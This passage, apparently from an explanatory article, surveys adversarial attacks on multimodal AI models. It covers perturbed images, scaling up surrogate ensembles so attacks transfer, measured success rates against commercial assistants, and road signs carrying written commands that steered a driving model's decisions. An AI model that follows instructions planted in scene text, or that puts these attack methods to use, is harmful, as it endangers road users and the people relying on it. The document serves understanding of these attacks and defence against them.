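Reasoning may help less against attacks on images than against attacks on text. When an attack hides an instruction in a web page, the model still receives the full text and can work out that it should ignore the instruction. With a perturbed image, the encoder may give the language model a representation of the wrong object, and reasoning cannot recover information that the encoder has lost. Reasoning could still help if some information from the original image remains, for instance by revealing that the supposed ship is on a lawn.

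Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested three reasoning models with newer attacks, including their own. Their attack succeeded on 81 per cent of pairs with OpenAI's o3, 57 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, and 60 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 using extended thinking. The version they used prepared each image without querying the target model.

The Claude result allows a rough comparison, because they also tested Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking.

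| Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 9% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack | 20% | 13% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack | 64% | 60% |

With only 100 pairs per test, all three differences could be due to chance. A small benefit is possible, but none of the differences resembles the fall towards zero that OpenAI found for some text attacks. That may partly be because the task was only to describe a picture, which does little to make a model check its first interpretation.

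### More surrogates for the attacker

Attackers can use scale too. The growing number of open models gives them more surrogates, and a perturbation that fools many different networks is more likely to fool one they have never seen. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the benefit by computing targeted attacks on between one and 64 image classifiers at once. With T for the number of surrogates, success on an unseen model roughly followed

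success rate = α log T + C

where α and C depend on the target model and the chosen label. Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Suppose one surrogate gives a success rate of 10 per cent and 64 give 70. Those 64 are six doublings, worth 10 points each, so the next 10 points would take another 64 surrogates. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100 per cent.

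Liu and colleagues compare surrogates to training examples. A perturbation computed on one network can exploit that network's quirks, just as a classifier can memorise a small training set. A larger set of surrogates has fewer quirks in common, so the attack relies more on features that most networks use. The perturbations also began to look more like the target object as surrogates were added. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer.

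Simply averaging the surrogates' gradients worked less well because, with many ordinary networks, the gradients pointed in such different directions that they largely cancelled out. Liu and colleagues needed methods that reduce this conflict to get the steady improvement.

Using more surrogates also raised the attack success rate on two adversarially trained classifiers by over 20 percentage points, even though all the surrogates were ordinary networks. Both classifiers had been trained with one-step attacks, however, so the results don't show that a large ensemble would defeat networks trained against PGD.

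Liu and colleagues used 12 CLIP encoders to attack commercial assistants. They report success rates above 90 per cent on GPT-4o, but the rate depended heavily on the object they wanted the model to mention. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it was 99 per cent for a cat and 52 per cent for a car. At 8/255, it fell to 58 and 22 per cent. These figures count an attack as successful if the description merely mentioned the object. A stricter test, which rejected badly distorted images, gave success rates above 30 per cent for most objects at 8/255.

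### From image files to the road

In all these tests, the model received the image file exactly as the attacker had made it. Jia and colleagues found that even simple processing weakens the attack. On the set of 100 pairs, compressing the images as JPEGs lowered the average success rate from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5 per cent. These attacks were not designed to withstand the processing, so an attacker who planned for it would probably succeed more often.

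The results show that large multimodal models are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but a faint pattern on a sign might not fool one in a moving car, because a car's camera changes an image much more than a median filter does. Attackers would probably need a more visible pattern, as they did in 2017, when they used stickers.

Attackers may also be able to use plain words. In *CHAI* (2026), Burbano and colleagues put readable instructions on signs in the scene and searched automatically for wordings that would change a model's decisions. One target was DriveLM, a research model that answers questions about a car's surroundings and proposes the car's next action. The signs changed DriveLM's decision in 81.8 per cent of trials.

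If a model turns left because someone has put up a board saying "Turn left", it has read the board correctly but wrongly treated the words as an instruction it should follow. This differs from reading a perturbed stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", where the network misreads the sign. The board isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the model and a person read it the same way. A classifier with 17 kinds of road sign could not make the mistake of obeying the board, since none of its classes means "do what this text says".

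A model that read every sign as people do would, by definition, have no adversarial examples among signs. It would still be vulnerable to written commands, an attack that works only on models that can read. Better reading might even make it more vulnerable, because it could also read small, slanted or handwritten commands.

A car also can't ignore text, because drivers have to obey a temporary "Road closed" board, even one handwritten by a road crew. The model has to judge whether a sign has authority over traffic, using clues such as its shape and position, the map, and what other vehicles are doing. The car can also have limits that no sign can override, such as never entering a crossing while someone is on it, even if a board says "Proceed".

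### Language models in cars

Multimodal models have begun to move from research into vehicles, usually alongside other driving software. *DriveVLM* (2024), from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes a system that combines a vision-language model with a conventional driving pipeline, partly because the language model is slow. The researchers ran it on a production vehicle. In December 2025, the driverless taxi operator Waymo said its driving system includes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for rare situations such as a burning vehicle on the road.

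With such a design, one wrong description doesn't necessarily determine what the car does, because other components also detect objects and plan its path. However, those components can't establish whether the car should obey a written sign.

Researchers have also tested pixel changes and patches on driving models of this kind. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes perturbations designed to keep working when the question and the camera view change, and reports success on several research models. *PhysPatch* (2025) restricts the change to a patch located where someone could physically put one, and reports that these patches can steer the driving decisions of both open and commercial multimodal models. Neither paper tested the complete driving software of a car on sale.
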